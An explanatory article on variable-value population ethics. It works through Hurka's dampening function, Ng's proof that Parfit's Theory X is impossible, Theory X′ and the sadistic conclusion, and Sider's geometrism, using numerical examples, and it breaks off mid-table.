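# Variable-value population ethics and Parfit's Theory X: Hurka, Ng and Sider

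## The repugnant conclusion and Hurka's proposal that extra lives count for less

On variable-value views in population ethics, an extra happy life adds less value the more lives there are. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed such views in 1983 as a compromise between two older theories, one based only on total human welfare and the other only on average welfare. Both older theories seem to go wrong when a choice affects how many people will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit made their problems famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and gave the name "Theory X" to the better theory that nobody had yet found. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements, and in 1991 the philosopher Theodore Sider developed a theory of diminishing value that avoids the usual objection to views like Hurka's.

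### Totals, averages and what Parfit wanted

A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists and how many people there are. Greaves argues in *Population axiology* that even someone who denies that we must always bring about the best outcome needs such a theory, because any plausible ethics gives some weight to how good outcomes are, and decisions about having children or limiting climate change affect how many people will ever live.

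The theories at issue start from welfare levels, which are numbers for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Zero marks a neutral life. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) take this to be a life that is as good for the person as one without any experiences. A life with a positive level is worth living. On the *total view*, the better of two outcomes is the one with the greater sum of welfare, and on the *average view*, it is the one with the greater average welfare.

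Suppose population A consists of ten people, each at 100, and population Z consists of a thousand people, each at 2, whose lives are barely worth living. The total is 1,000 in A and 2,000 in Z, so Z is better on the total view. Making A larger or happier would not avoid the problem, because a large enough Z would still have a higher total. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, gives the general rule that more than *nu*/*v* people at a low level *v* have a higher total than *n* people at a high level *u*. Against A, 501 people at 2 are enough, and at a level of 0.01 it would take just over 100,000. Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

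The lives in Z could be barely worth living because they are long and drab, because their ecstasies only just outweigh their agonies, or because they are happy but very short. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion because they think ordinary privileged lives are themselves not far above zero, so Z would look much like the world we know. Arrhenius replies that this is a claim about where actual people stand on the welfare scale. It may be true, but it doesn't change the comparison, since we can still imagine lives far better than ours and ask whether a large enough population at welfare level 2 would be an improvement on them.

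The average view avoids this problem because A's average is 100 and Z's is 2, however many people Z contains. Its weakness appears when there are very few people. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, uses an example of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve are the only people, each at 100. They could create a hundred more people, each at 99, with no effect on their own welfare. The average would drop from 100 to just over 99, so on the average view the world would be worse, and Adam and Eve ought to remain alone. That is very hard to believe, since the hundred would have superb lives, only slightly worse than Adam's and Eve's.

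This verdict reflects a more general idea, the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people with lives worth living does not make an outcome worse if it affects no one else. The total view satisfies this principle, but the average view does not. Parfit wanted Theory X to avoid the repugnant conclusion without having absurd implications of this sort. It also had to solve what he called the non-identity problem, that a policy that changes who is born seems to harm nobody, even when the people it produces are badly off. Finally, it had to resolve a paradox in which mere additions, followed by apparently harmless redistribution, lead step by step from a world like A to a world like Z.

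### The last of a species

In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) starts from the view, which many of us hold, that increases in population have more value when there are few people than when there are many, leaving aside their effects on people who already exist. Adam and Eve's hundred children matter a great deal, but a hundred more people at the same level of welfare seem to matter less in a world of billions.

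The paper supports this with an analogy. As Sider reports it, when a species is close to dying out we take great trouble to save the animals that remain, just because so few are left, and perhaps the same holds for people. *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv* (Grill 2015), a Swedish paper on the badness of human extinction, reports that Hurka finds earlier support in Leibniz, Kant and Thomas Aquinas, who all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species, and that he proposes extending the idea to humanity. Hurka therefore has two motives from the start, to give extra lives a diminishing value and to explain why it matters that humanity goes on.

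We can care about a species' survival without thinking that each member's welfare counts for more in itself when numbers are low. *Rarity and Endangerment*, a later paper on the value of rare animals, asks why a Javan rhino should be more precious because so few are left, and offers several answers that have little to do with the number of rhinos in itself. Visitors may enjoy seeing a rare creature, a fertile rhino may help keep the species going, or rarity may merely draw our attention to a value the animal already had. If the extra value of the last rhinos is mostly instrumental, the analogy is good evidence that we care about the species' survival but rather weak evidence that each rhino's welfare matters more. An infertile rhino would contribute little to survival, but on a variable-value view the welfare of a childless person in a tiny population gets the same high weight as anyone else's.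 The Adam and Eve case supports Hurka's point better than the rhino case does.

### The dampening function

Hurka presents the proposal as a graph of a population's value against its size, with a separate curve for each level of average welfare. A population's value is the height, at its size, of the curve for its average welfare. Each curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

For a population in which everyone has the same welfare level, the simpler version of the view comes to a short formula:

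value = *f*(*n*) × welfare level

Here *n* is the number of people, and *f* is a dampening function that replaces the *n* of the total view. Setting *f*(*n*) = *n* gives the total view, and a constant *f* gives the average view. Hurka's kind of *f* lies in between, rising with each extra person but by less each time. If welfare is unequal, the average replaces the common level, as in Sider's reading of Hurka and in the theory Ng later called Theory X′.

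A simple function of the right shape is

*f*(*n*) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... (*n* terms, each nine tenths of the one before),

which equals 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). One person gives 1, two give 1.9, ten give about 6.51, and no number of people gives more than 10. The table applies it to the cases so far, along with one that becomes important shortly.

| Population | Total view | Average view | *f*(*n*) × average |
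|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Eve alone | 200 | 100 | 190 |
| Adam and Eve, plus a hundred people at 99 | 10,100 | 99.02 | 990 |
| A: ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 651 |
| Z: a thousand people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 20 |
| A, plus one person at 1 | 1,001 | 91 | 624 |

On these figures, Adam and Eve do well to have their children, and A is much better than Z. Adding more people to Z would not change this ranking, because Z's value is already very close to its limit of 10 × 2.

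A view of this form avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if *f* is bounded, a result that Bossert and colleagues also recount. If *f* never exceeds some number *F*, a population at the low level *v* has a value of at most *Fv*, whatever its size, and for small enough *v* that is less than the value of a given population of excellent lives. If *f* rises without limit, then however low *v* is, a large enough population at that level is better than any given rival. Diminishing value alone is not enough, since the square root of *n* grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling. If *f* is the square root of *n*, A has a value of about 316, and a population at level 2 is better than A once it has more than 25,000 members.

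The formula doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be. Replacing 0.9 with 0.999 in the example raises the ceiling from 10 to 1,000. The function is still bounded, and lives at a low enough level still cannot add up to something better than A. But A now has a value of about 996 and Z about 1,265, so Z is better. Someone who rejected the total view because of this comparison would face the same problem here. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, object that any such view has to attach moral significance to particular absolute numbers to say where "small" ends and "large" begins. They find it hard to see how anyone could choose those numbers without considering how many people the solar system or the universe can hold, which is a constraint and should have no bearing on value.

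### Two versions, and value over time

Hurka offers two versions, V1 (the formula above) and V2. Sider discusses only V1, but Hurka preferred V2, for reasons that Grill sets out. On V1, doubling average welfare always doubles value, but doubling the number of people always less than doubles it, because *f* flattens. Doubling welfare is therefore always better than doubling the population, even when only a few people are left. Two people at welfare 50 have a value of 95. Raising them to 100 gives 190, while adding two more people at 50 gives only 172. Someone who worries about extinction might well think it better to add the two people.

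V2 permits it. In this version extra points of average welfare also have diminishing value, so each curve on the graph has a different shape. We can roughly approximate this by replacing average welfare with its square root, though this is not Hurka's formula. Doubling welfare then multiplies value by about 1.41. Going from two people to four multiplies it by 1.81, so adding people is better at that size, but going from twenty to forty multiplies it by only 1.12.

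Hurka applies both versions to the people alive at a given time and then adds up the values over time, whereas most later writers count everyone who ever lives and consider whole lives. His choice makes sense given the problems he had found with each way of averaging he compared in an earlier paper, *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982). If we average over whole lives, and people so far have had 100,000 units of happiness each but their descendants would have "only" 90,000, we ought to let the human race die out. Averaging at each moment and adding up the results avoids this, because a happy future adds a lot to the total and an empty one adds nothing. This makes the method attractive to someone who wants to capture the value of humanity's survival.

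But this has a drawback, which the 1982 paper had already identified. If everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year except for one person who enjoys 900, that person is very happy but lowers the average at every moment, so the moment-by-moment average view requires us to kill them. V1 has the same implication once the population is large. Adding up moments also brings back something like the repugnant conclusion, as Hurka had observed of the average view. The same is true of V1, because it limits the value of numbers at any one time but not the value of duration. If the values in the table were values per year, a history that always looked like Z would be better than one that always looked like A if it lasted 33 times as long.

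*Killing and Average Utility*, a 2010 blog post, gives Hurka's reply on killing in his own words. He says that principles for ranking populations were never meant to be the whole of morality. They need "supplementary principles setting constraints which we must not violate", above all against taking the lives of existing people, and we should test them only on cases where those constraints are not in play, that is, on increases in population. The post answers this well with a case in which lightning kills the people who are happy but below average. Nobody has violated a constraint, but we think the outcome is worse, and a theory of better and worse outcomes should agree. The obvious remedy is to count whole lives. Killing someone then shortens their life, which normally makes it worse, but the life still counts, so the average falls. However, this gives up the protection against extinction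 that counting moment by moment had provided. Grill accepts that we should aggregate over lives, and concludes that the welfare of individual lives then cannot account for the value of humanity's survival.

### The price of a below-average life

Counting whole lives does not solve the problem in the last row of the table. A has ten people at 100. Adding one person at 1, whose life is worth living and who affects nobody else, raises *f* from 6.51 to 6.86 but lowers the average from 100 to 91. The fall in the average outweighs the rise in *f*, so value drops from about 651 to 624, which violates the Mere Addition Principle.

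Grill writes that on Hurka's view an additional life with positive welfare always has positive value. That is right if the newcomer is at or above the existing average, but it cannot be right in general. For V1 we can work out exactly where the threshold lies. Adding one person to *n* people leaves value unchanged when the newcomer's level equals the existing average multiplied by

(*n* + 1) × *f*(*n*) / *f*(*n* + 1) − *n*.

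With the function used here, the welfare threshold above which an added person improves the population is about 10 for Adam and Eve, so nearly any decent life is an improvement. The threshold is about 44 for A and 99.97 for a hundred people at 100, where the view is nearly the same as the average view. The features that give acceptable results for Adam and Eve and rank Z low also imply that adding an eleventh person with welfare below about 44 makes A worse.

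Sider records that Hurka acknowledges this implication and regards it as tolerable. *Killing and Average Utility* reports in a comment that Hurka points to other kinds of value, such as aesthetic value, where mere additions can clearly make things worse. For example, an extra movement that is pleasant but undistinguished might spoil a symphony, even if it would be nice to hear by itself. If adding a good part to a piece of music need not make the whole better, we should not assume that adding good lives must make a population better.

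The analogy shows that the implication is coherent. It shows more only if populations are relevantly like symphonies, and an objector can reply that an extra person, unlike an extra movement, has a life that is good for that person. This is what makes the Mere Addition Principle attractive. One commenter on the post imagines creating simulated people with short but happy lives, who would be glad to exist and would also make everyone else better off. If the average fell, the average view would still condemn creating them, and a variable-value view may do so too when numbers are large. The post's author answers that this argument assumes that all our reasons come from individual lives considered one at a time, when the question is whether the shape of the whole matters too. That is a fair description of the disagreement, but it leaves Hurka with a defence and no positive argument that the newcomer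 at 1 makes things worse. Sider reports a different objection, raised by James Hudson in 1987, that on such views whether it is right to create a happy person can depend on how well long-dead people lived.

### Hurka's later repair

When average welfare is below zero, the formula has a fault that the aesthetic analogy does not justify. In the negative counterpart of A, ten people have lives full of misery, each at −100, and the value of the population is −651. Adding an eleventh person at −1 raises the average to −91 and the value to −624. The formula therefore implies that creating someone with a life not worth living would be an improvement, merely because the others are so much worse off.

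In March 2000, commenting on a paper at a conference on utilitarianism, Hurka suggested a way to prevent this. Blackorby and colleagues credit the idea to those comments and call the result the restricted number-dampened family. When average welfare is positive, value is *f*(*n*) times the average, as before. When the average is zero or negative, value is total welfare. The ten miserable people then have a value of −1,000, and adding the eleventh lowers it to −1,001, so the addition correctly counts as bad.

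The repair also requires a restriction on *f*. If *f* rose from 1 for one person to 4 for two, adding a person at −2 to a world containing one person at 4 would leave its value unchanged, since the new average of 1 times 4 is again 4. Blackorby and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that *f*(*n*)/*n* never increase, and any *f* with steadily diminishing steps, such as the one used here, meets that condition. More curiously, a fall in the average still lowers value much more below zero than above it. For a thousand people, a fall from 1 to 0 lowers value by about 10 units, while a further fall from 0 to −1 lowers it by 1,000, because the ceiling applies only to good lives.

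The restriction changes nothing for populations with positive average welfare. The restricted view still blocks the repugnant conclusion if *f* is bounded, and adding a person at welfare level 1 to A still lowers A's value from 651 to 624.

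## Ng's proof that Theory X is impossible

On Hurka's view, adding a happy person to A can make it worse. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, proved that if adding happy people never makes an outcome worse, and if making a population both perfectly equal and better off in total always improves it, then the repugnant conclusion follows. The problem with Hurka's view therefore does not come from the details of his formula.

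### From A to Z in two steps

Take A and Z again, and put a third population between them.

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same ten at 100, plus 990 people at 1 | 1,990 | 1.99 |
| Z | the same thousand people, all at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

A+ contains the ten people in A, who are as well off as before, and 990 more people whose lives are worth living. By the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is not worse than A.

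We get from A+ to Z by taking 98 from each of the original ten and giving 1 to each of the others. The ten lose 980 and the rest gain 990, so the total rises and everyone ends up equally well off. This step relies on a principle Ng calls Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one with the same people and a lower total (and so a lower average). Z is therefore better than A+.

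The last premise is transitivity. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A.

Nothing depends on these particular figures. Start with *n* people at any high level *u*, and pick any low level *v* above zero. Add *m* people at a level *w* that is lower still but positive, and then put everyone at *v*. The total goes up whenever

*m* > *n*(*u* − *v*) / (*v* − *w*).

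For A, with *v* = 2 and *w* = 1, this means more than 980 newcomers. With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.005, it means about 200,000. As *w* shrinks towards zero, the required size of Z falls towards *nu*/*v*, the point beyond which Z becomes better than A on the total view. So the premises imply not only the repugnant conclusion but also that a population whose members are all equally well off, at a lower level than in A, is better than A as soon as its total is even slightly higher. Huemer (2008) notices this too, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, and takes it as a reason to accept the total view in general.

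Parfit's own paradox reaches Z through repeated rounds of addition and levelling, as Chappell describes in *Value Holism* (2011). Suppose each round doubles the population by adding people at half the existing level, then moves everyone to 76 per cent of the existing level. From A, the first round adds ten people at 50 and leaves all twenty at 76. After fifteen rounds there are about 328,000 people at 1.6. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, points out that a single very large addition has the same effect as many small ones.

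More importantly, Parfit and Ng drew different conclusions from the argument. Parfit saw a set of claims that all seem true but cannot all be true, and he kept looking for a theory that would explain which to give up. Ng treated the claims as requirements on Theory X and concluded that no theory can meet them all.

Parfit's requirements may not have been quite so strong. Beard and Kaczmarek write in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Parfit asked for a theory that solves the mere addition paradox. A theory could do that by explaining why some mere additions are bad, and Parfit later had doubts about the Mere Addition Principle when the newcomers would have far worse lives than everyone else. Ng proved that no transitive theory can satisfy both the Mere Addition Principle and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism while avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Anyone still looking for Theory X has to say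 which of these conditions to drop.

### Value holism and mere addition

Most opponents of the repugnant conclusion drop the Mere Addition Principle. Ng defends it by comparing an unborn person to an existing person whose welfare is zero. If nobody else's welfare changes, creating someone at level 1 is as good as raising that existing person from 0 to 1. The original ten are at 100 in A+ by definition, so anyone who objects that the inequality would upset them is describing a different population. Being neutral about creating happy people, as the philosopher Jan Narveson was, doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion either, because if A+ and A are equally good, Z is still better than both.

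Chappell thinks this defence assumes what it needs to show. On *value holism*, what a life contributes to the value of the world depends on what other lives there are, so a life can be good in itself and still make the world worse, just as laughter is usually good but not at a funeral. Asking "where's the harm?" about the 990 newcomers assumes that any harm must be in their lives. A holist compares A and A+ directly, and may well judge that a world in which everyone flourishes is better than one in which nearly everyone has a mediocre life.

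Huemer tries to block this escape by making the addition benefit everybody. In his version, the original ten rise from 100 to 100.5 when the 990 arrive. The total is then 1,995, still below Z's 2,000, so the rest of the proof goes through. The ten would prefer the new world for their own sakes, and the newcomers would be glad to be alive. Huemer appeals to what he calls the Modal Pareto Principle, that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest.

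Chappell replies that this principle, too, applies to lives one at a time. It would have independent support if outcomes could be bad only by being bad for someone, but a defender of the total view cannot believe that. If we choose A over Z, the people who would have existed in Z never exist and so cannot be worse off, which means any reason to prefer Z must be impersonal. Once we allow impersonal reasons, the shape of the whole population could provide some of them.

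This is a good reply to a defender of the total view, but it doesn't make the benign additions any easier to reject. In an email printed in the blog post *No theory X in shining armour*, Ng gives a harder case against the average view. A hundred million people each have a welfare of 100. We can raise them all to 110 and create another hundred million people at 80, which lowers the average to 95. Holism seems most persuasive when the added lives are drab, but here they are very good, and it is difficult to see what is wrong with the shape of the larger population.

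### Intransitive and imprecise rankings

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels would rather give up transitivity. As Huemer reports their view, a slightly weaker pleasure can be better than a stronger one if it lasts long enough, but no amount of very mild pleasure is as good as many years of ecstasy. A series of ever weaker but longer pleasures can therefore improve at each step and still end worse than it began. In the same way, we could say that Z is better than A+, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that A is better than Z.

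Huemer has two arguments against intransitivity. In the benign version of the example, someone with these views thinks A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. If they start with A, they should be willing to pay a little to swap it for A+, a little more to swap that for Z, and a little more to get A back. They then have A again, but less money. Some defenders of intransitivity reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options, but Huemer finds no reason to think so that doesn't already assume intransitivity.

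The other argument relies on comparisons of value rather than on choices. Suppose four unrelated goods, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, form a circle: *p* is better than *q*, *q* than *r*, *r* than *s*, and *s* than *p*. Then *p* and *r* together should be better than *q* and *s* together, because *p* is better than *q* and *r* is better than *s*. But *q* is better than *r* and *s* is better than *p*, so *q* and *s* together should also be better than *p* and *r* together. A defender of Temkin and Rachels could deny that we may combine comparisons in this way, perhaps because how good something is depends on what we compare it with. However, that leaves very little of the idea that a population axiology ranks outcomes.

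A less drastic option is to keep transitivity but deny that we can always rank two outcomes precisely. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, traces this suggestion to Parfit, who proposed in 1984 that A+ might be neither worse than A nor at least as good as A. Similarly, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet they were not exactly equal, since a slightly more accomplished Bach would still not have been a greater genius than Einstein.

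One way to make this exact is to subtract a "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up, repeating this for every critical level in some range, say from 0 to 5. One population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. A+ scores 990 more than A at a critical level of 0 but 3,960 less at 5, so neither is at least as good as the other. Z scores higher than A+ at every level, but higher than A only at the low ones. We can then say without contradiction that A+ is not worse than A, Z is better than A+, and Z is not better than A.

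However, Z is not *worse* than A either. This holds for any theory that escapes Ng's proof in the same way, because if A were better than Z, and Z is better than A+, then A would be better than A+ by transitivity. Nebel calls this result the weak repugnant conclusion. Ng had anticipated it, and held that having to call the huge population even "not worse" is an instance of the repugnant conclusion. Raising the bottom of the range to 3 would make A better than Z, but it would also make A+ worse than A, so we would again be denying mere addition.

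Nebel also endorses John Broome's objection that imprecision usually arises when different values conflict, as when Sartre's student had to choose between fighting in the war and looking after his mother. If the only value at stake is that of good lives, A+ contains more of it than A, so nothing makes the comparison imprecise.

Parfit kept working on imprecision until his death. Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (2016) discusses Parfit's proposal that populations of different sizes are often only imprecisely comparable. Parfit later combined imprecision with the idea that the best lives differ in kind from those barely worth living. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that his late principles together meet all his requirements for Theory X. Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* argues that the late view still has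 objectionable implications. Few people want to deny Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, though Sider's geometrism violates it.

### Ng's own verdict

Ng thinks all the premises are true and accepts the repugnant conclusion, as Huemer and Tännsjö do. He must therefore explain why it seems so clearly false. *No theory X in shining armour* quotes his example of three worlds: one person with a welfare of 100 billion, a billion people with 200 each, and a billion billion people with 0.001 each. Most of us prefer the middle world, Ng suggests, because it resembles our own and we are unwilling to give up either our numbers or our standard of living. But if the billion are better than the single person because their total is greater, the billion billion should be better still.

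The example is weaker evidence of partiality than it seems, because a variable-value view can also rank the middle world highest. If we choose the fraction in the dampening function so that the ceiling is one billion, the three worlds have values of about 100 billion, 126 billion and one million. Our preference for the middle world could come from partiality or from a belief that extra lives have diminishing value.

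Huemer adds other sources of error. Many of us can't picture the difference between a million and a billion, and we are bad at adding up small quantities. Hardly anyone would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. We may also mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one. These are reasonable grounds to distrust our reaction to populations of billions. But Z in our example has only a thousand people, a number we can grasp quite well, and many of us will still think it worse than A.

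Ng softens the conclusion by separating ideal morality from what we may choose. Ng holds that the total view is correct for impartial comparisons. But people give their own welfare more weight than other people's, and Ng allows existing people as a group to give their welfare more weight than that of people who might exist. Suppose the ten people in A could turn their world into Z. They would lose 980 units of welfare between them, and 990 new people would have a total of 1,980. If the ten give the new people's welfare less than about half the weight of their own, they will keep A. When a choice affects only people in the far future, no existing person's welfare is at stake, so Ng says we should maximize the total.

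This makes the view easier to accept, but it will not satisfy somebody who objects to the ranking itself. On Ng's view, Z is still better than A, although the ten may choose not to bring it about. If the choice were between A and Z a million years from now, the view would favour Z.

### Theory X′

For people who cannot accept this, Ng describes, but does not adopt, an alternative called Theory X′, which multiplies average welfare by a dampening function. Bossert and colleagues trace the full version, which covers unequal as well as equal populations, to work Ng published in 1986. Ng's dampening function is the one in our example, with any fraction between 0 and 1 in place of 0.9.

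With 0.9, the values of A, A+ and Z are about 651, 19.9 and 20. Theory X′ therefore implies that Z is better than A+, but it blocks the step from A to A+ because A+ is much worse than A. On this theory, adding 990 people with lives worth living is as bad as lowering the original ten from 100 to about 3, which would also give a value of 19.9.

Ng nevertheless says that Theory X′ meets all of Parfit's requirements except the Mere Addition Principle "in less compelling cases". The principle is supposed to be most compelling when the newcomers are not much worse off than the existing people and the population is fairly small. A+ does look like a less compelling case, since the newcomers are a hundred times worse off.

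The step-by-step version of the argument is a better test. Adding ten people at 50 to A raises its value from 651 to 659, and putting all twenty at 76 raises it again, to 668. But adding twenty people at 38 then lowers it to 562. The newcomers are again half as well off as the others, and the population is still only forty. Once *f* is close to its ceiling, even adding people at 99 per cent of the existing level lowers the value.

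With a fraction closer to one, such as 0.999, A+ has a value of about 1,258 and is better than A. But Z is then also better than A, as we saw earlier and as the proof requires. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, find the same tension with more realistic figures. Given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are, two leading variable-value views behave almost like the total view if they preserve even a very weak instance of mere addition.

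### The sadistic conclusion

Under Theory X′, adding happy people can make a population worse, even worse than adding an unhappy person would. Suppose we must add to A either one person at −10, whose life is not worth living, or ten people at 1. With the unhappy person, the average is 90 and the value is about 618. With the ten happy people, the average is 50.5 and the value is about 444. Theory X′ therefore implies that we should create the person who will suffer. This is what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with lives not worth living than people with lives worth living. Hurka's later repair makes no difference here, because both averages are positive.

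Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thinks the name is unfair for a related view, on which good lives below some critical level have negative value. People who hold that view would regret the existence of anyone who suffers. But he cannot see how the view could be true.

Chappell is more willing to accept the sadistic conclusion. If adding one mediocre life can make the world somewhat worse, adding a great many can make it much worse, and this could easily outweigh the harm of adding one moderately bad life. There may be very little difference between a life just above zero and one just below it. If we already accept that the ten people at 1 make A worse, accepting the verdict about the person at −10 is only a small further step.

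But the newcomers can also have superb lives. A population of a hundred people at welfare level 100 has a value of almost exactly 1,000. Adding one person at −100, whose life is as bad as theirs are good, lowers it to 980, while adding a hundred people at 95 instead lowers it to 975. So on this view it would be better to create one person in terrible misery than a hundred people with superb lives, and Chappell's point about mediocre lives doesn't make that easier to accept.

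Changing the dampening function would not remove the problem. Bossert and colleagues prove that, across a much wider class of variable-value views, any view with a certain "limit property" implies the sadistic conclusion if it avoids the repugnant one. The limit property requires that the inequalities among any given group eventually cease to matter as the population containing it grows. A variable-value view that avoids both conclusions must therefore let some of those inequalities continue to matter however many people we add.

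## Hudson's hermit and Sider's geometrism

Hurka thought we could accept a theory on which adding a happy person sometimes makes the world worse. In *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987), James Hudson argued that we could not, and that every compromise between the total and average views has this fault. Sider's 1991 paper is a reply to Hudson. It never mentions Ng's proof, although its theory violates one of Ng's premises.

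### The hermit and the ancient Egyptians

Suppose we can either create a hermit who will live at level 50 and never interact with anyone, or do nothing. On the average view, what we ought to do depends on the welfare of everyone who ever lives, including the ancient Egyptians. If very many Egyptians lived at level 80, creating the hermit would lower the average and be wrong, but if they lived at level 20, it would raise the average and be right. Sider, who reports the argument, agrees with Hudson that this is absurd.

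Hurka's view has the same problem. With the dampening function used so far, a hundred Egyptians at welfare level 100 have a value of almost 1,000, and adding the hermit lowers it to about 995. If the Egyptians had been at level 40, adding the hermit would have raised the value from about 400 to about 401.

Hudson thought this was unavoidable. He argued that a compromise theory must resemble the average view for large populations to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and so must "bear the crushing weight of the objections" to that view. Sider set out to refute this general claim. To do so, he needed only one theory that gives extra lives diminishing value, avoids the repugnant conclusion and never implies that creating the hermit is wrong.

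### How geometrism works

Sider calls his theory *geometrism*. It puts the people in a population into two lists. Everyone with a life at zero or above goes into the first, from the best life down, and everyone with a life below zero goes into the other, from the worst life up. We then divide the welfare of the *i*-th person in each list by *r* to the power *i* − 1, where *r* is some number greater than 1, and add everything up:

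value = (*u*₁ + *u*₂/*r* + *u*₃/*r*² + ...) + (*v*₁ + *v*₂/*r* + *v*₃/*r*² + ...)

Here the *u*'s are the good lives and the *v*'s are the bad ones. If 1/*r* is 0.9, the best life counts in full, the next best counts for 0.9, the one after that for 0.81, and so on. These weights are the steps of our dampening function, so geometrism and Theory X′ agree exactly about equal populations. They differ when people are unequally well off, because Theory X′ applies the discount to the number of people and geometrism applies it to each life according to its place in the list.

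Adding a good life always raises the value. For example, three people at 100, 60 and 20 have a value of 100 + 54 + 16.2 = 170.2. If someone at 50 is added, the newcomer takes third place and the person at 20 moves down to fourth. The top two places are unchanged, third place has gone from 20 to 50, and fourth place was previously empty. No place is worse and two are better, so the value must rise, in this case to about 209. The person at 20 counts for slightly less than before, but the newcomer adds more than this loss. The same reasoning works wherever the newcomer enters the list, and in reverse it shows that adding a bad life always lowers the value. Geometrism therefore satisfies the Mere Addition Principle and avoids the sadistic conclusion.

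It also puts a ceiling on the value of any number of equally good lives. Let *S* be the sum for an endless list of lives at level *k*. Without its first life, the list is the same as before except that everything is divided by *r* once more, so *S* = *k* + *S*/*r*, which gives

*S* = *k* / (1 − 1/*r*).

With 1/*r* at 0.9 this is 10*k*, the same ceiling as on Theory X′, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. Sider thinks the most plausible versions have *r* close to 1, but, as with Theory X′, a fraction of 0.999 would make Z better than A.

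Geometrism may not be a compromise in Hudson's sense. Sider shows that it resembles the average view in large populations where everyone is equally well off. But it differs from the average view in unequal ones. A+ and Z have averages of 1.99 and 2, but their values under geometrism are about 655 and 20.

### The cost to equality

Those two figures also show how geometrism escapes Ng's proof. Adding the 990 people at level 1 to A raises its value slightly, from 651 to 655, so geometrism allows the step that Theory X′ blocks, but it blocks the next one, from A+ to Z. Taking 98 from each of the original ten lowers the value by about 638, and giving 1 to each of the others adds only about 3.5, because they are so far down the list. Z is therefore much worse than A+, although it is perfectly equal and has a higher total, which violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.

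Two people are enough for a violation. If one lives at 19 and the other at 0.5, the value is 19.45, but if both live at 10, it is only 19. Geometrism favours the unequal pair, even though it has the lower total and one of its members has a life barely worth living. Arrhenius proves that this can happen with any equal population of at least two good lives. If we lower one person's welfare and raise another's by slightly less, the result is better according to geometrism so long as the gain is more than nine tenths of the loss.

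In larger populations, much smaller gains are enough to outweigh large losses. Suppose a thousand people live at 100, and we can raise one of them to 101 by lowering nine hundred of the others to 1. The gain adds 1 to the value, while the losses subtract less than 0.03, because the first hundred places in the list account for nearly all the weight. Choosing *r* closer to 1 makes this less severe in a population of a thousand, but the problem returns in larger ones. If *r* is 0.999, one unit for the best-off person matters as much as about 22,000 units for the person in ten-thousandth place.

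Sider concedes in a footnote that geometrism has "rather extreme results" about distributive justice. Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, shows that changing the weights would not help. Pivato considers a wide family of theories that use Sider's two lists but allow any increasing function of welfare at each place. No theory in this family can both avoid the repugnant conclusion and ensure that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, the value of a life at some low level must shrink towards zero further down the list of good lives, because otherwise enough such lives would add up to any total. But the condition on transfers requires small amounts of welfare to count for at least as much further down the list as they do higher up. The most Pivato can offer is a theory that favours equality among people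 above some threshold and disregards it among those barely above zero.

### Bad lives and two hermits

Among bad lives geometrism does favour equality, since the worst life counts in full. Two people at −10 have a value of −19, which is better than the −19.45 of two people at −19 and −0.5. But the total disvalue of bad lives is also limited. However many people live at −10, their lives never total worse than −100. Two people at 60 have a value of 114, so a world with these two and a trillion people at −10 would be better than an empty world.

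Arrhenius describes an even worse case, in which a world is crowded with people who all live in the same hell. With a hundred of them at −100, the value is already within 0.03 of its lower limit of −1,000. If we then add one person at 1 and any number of further people at −100, the person at 1 is the only one in the list of good lives and counts in full, so the whole addition is an improvement. This is not the sadistic conclusion, because we are adding good and bad lives together, but it seems at least as hard to accept.

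This fault is easier to repair. Pivato notes that theories of this type can weight the two lists differently, so we could discount good lives and count every bad life in full. Adding a happy person would still always be good. But if the total value of good lives has a ceiling and the total disvalue of bad lives does not, then with 1/*r* at 0.9, just over 10,000 lives at −0.1 would outweigh any number of lives at 100.

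Sider also concedes that a variant of Hudson's argument applies to geometrism. Suppose we will create two hermits and can give them welfare levels of either 20 and 10 or 22 and 7. If nobody else ever lives, these options have values of 29 and 28.3, so we should choose 20 and 10. Now suppose there were ten ancient Egyptians, all at 15.

| | Hermits at 20 and 10 | Hermits at 22 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
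| Nobody else | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| Ten Egyptians at 15 | 111.1 | 112.1 |

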